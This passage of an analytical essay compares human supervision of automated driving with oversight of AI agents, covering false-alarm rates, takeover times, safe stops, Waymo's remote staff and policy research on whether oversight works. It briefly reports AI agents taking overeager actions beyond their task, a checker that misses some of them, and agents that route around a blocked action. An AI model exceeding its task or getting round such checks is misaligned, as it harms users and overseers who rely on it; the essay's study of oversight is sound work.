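An alarm lets a supervisor stop watching until it sounds, but when failures are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a failure, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of failures but also goes off in 1 per cent of normal cases. Only about 1 alarm in 11 would be genuine. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alarms genuine, which would give the supervisor a much better reason to respond.

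Designers usually accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, as Anthropic did with its second pass. The right balance depends on who deals with the false alarms. When the checker wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way and the user loses little, but a driver who brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. An alarm for a person therefore needs to be more selective than one for a machine, or to start with a gentler warning, such as a message that tells the driver to look at the road.

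### Takeover requests

At Level 3 automation, drivers can read or watch a film until the car asks them to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, measuring the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

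Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the time people needed to take over. People were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They were 1.41 seconds faster when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a purely visual request, though only a handful of studies tested this. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and many made people take over repeatedly, so a car owner's first takeover in six months could well be slower.

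Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists one group of young drivers who had been reading and whose takeover times averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 driver in 20 would have needed more than the 7 seconds that many experiments allow.

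These takeover times also end at the driver's first deliberate action, which may come well before the driver understands the situation. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into the next lane still has a takeover time of three seconds. Measuring only to the first action may be one reason these times are so much shorter than the 27 seconds that Saghafian and colleagues cite for recovering from a secondary task.

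The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. More time helps up to a point, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm because they can't yet see a problem. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a margin, but the request would come too late if the car mistook a sleepy driver for an alert one.

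At 110 kilometres an hour, a car must recognise a problem about 300 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. If the car misses the problem, an attentive Level 2 driver might still notice it, but a driver who is watching a film, as Level 3 allows, will not.

### Operating limits and safe stops

Restricting where and how fast a system runs gives both the machine and the person more time. If a stopped car comes into view 150 metres ahead, a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour reaches it in 4.9 seconds, and one at 70 in 7.7 seconds. The NTSB wants maximum speeds that match what each system can do, and asked Ford to limit how far drivers can set BlueCruise above the speed limit. It based these recommendations on crashes, not on a trial of lower limits. Drivers annoyed by the limits may also switch the system off and speed by hand, which could be safer or more dangerous depending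 on the driver.

A limit works only if the system can detect when it has reached that limit. Speed and location are easy to measure, but glare, fog and half-finished roadworks are harder to detect. Similarly, a company can bar an AI agent from the payments database, but "don't do more than the user asked" is harder to define, and an agent may exceed its task without accessing anything forbidden.

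When a supervisor doesn't respond, the system needs a safe default action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents pause instead of proceeding. This is sound advice for an agent waiting to send an email, but one that pauses halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable. Its designers therefore need to choose stopping points in advance.

The same difficulty is more dangerous in cars. Slowing down when the driver falls asleep keeps the car from continuing with no one watching the road, but it may stop in a motorway lane, where another car could hit it, as happened to the stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but many Level 2 systems cannot change lanes and find a clear space without help.

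### Driverless services

A driverless taxi has to make that stop itself, since nobody is in the driver's seat. Waymo employs remote staff to respond when its cars request help, such as with getting round a blocked lane, while the car still does the driving. Responding to requests is much easier to sustain than watching an uneventful video feed, because each request shows staff when and where to look. But the car still has to detect when it needs help. A power cut that darkened a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help at once, and those left waiting might block the road.

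Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The Waymo cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries. The largest reduction, 96 per cent, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

That is strong evidence that a service can be safe without anyone watching continuously, though the researchers worked for Waymo and human crash rates depend on how many crashes people report. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than one in 56.7 million miles of human driving. Because the comparison covers the whole service, it can't show how much the remote staff contribute or whether the result would hold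 in snow or in a privately owned car.

### Evidence that oversight works

Whoever decides to use a system also decides how much to ask of its supervisors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that they require people to do something that most of the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Green also argued that the promise that a person will catch the errors makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that they shouldn't use at all.

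Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who arrested a man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and the vendors blamed the people using the system, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the detective who used it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would have to justify its choice in writing and show that people can oversee the system, through experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Without evidence that the oversight works, the agency couldn't count it as a safeguard.

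One objection to asking less of supervisors is that people catch errors that machines miss. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions, partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, and its checker missed some of the 52. Even the testers in Anthropic's trial caught a few commands that the checker allowed.

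These cases are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't defeat Green's argument, since he doesn't propose removing people. His test would measure how much they add. For AI agents, that test needn't be large. If a supervisor catches 14 out of 14 planted failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that their detection rate is above 80 per cent, provided the planted failures resemble real ones. The test should also measure the harm that supervisors do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes risks from human intervention among those that oversight should reduce, and Green describes US judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people.

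European law leaves room for disagreement about how much proof is needed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) stresses the word "effectively" and argues that someone who approves everything without judging it is not an overseer. Neither reading specifies how many failures a company's supervisors must catch.

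In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the supervisor do most of her work before and after the agent acts. They imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students. No single approval prompt would have revealed this. So the professor writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which commitments matter, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did and revises the instructions.

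This measure requires less continuous attention but more thought. It can fail if the professor leaves something out, the agent doesn't follow the instructions, or nobody reads the record. The last seems likely, given how rarely developers read traces. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the documents could create an illusion of control. Their account is philosophical, so it offers no evidence that people would review them well.

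Baum and colleagues would hold the professor answerable for harm within her role even if she had done nothing wrong. She would owe the student an explanation but wouldn't necessarily deserve blame. This fits Green's concern about scapegoats if the person answering can change the instructions or withdraw the agent, but fits poorly if an employer writes the instructions and leaves a junior member of staff to answer for them. Baum and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents can reliably follow such instructions and people can inspect what the agents did.
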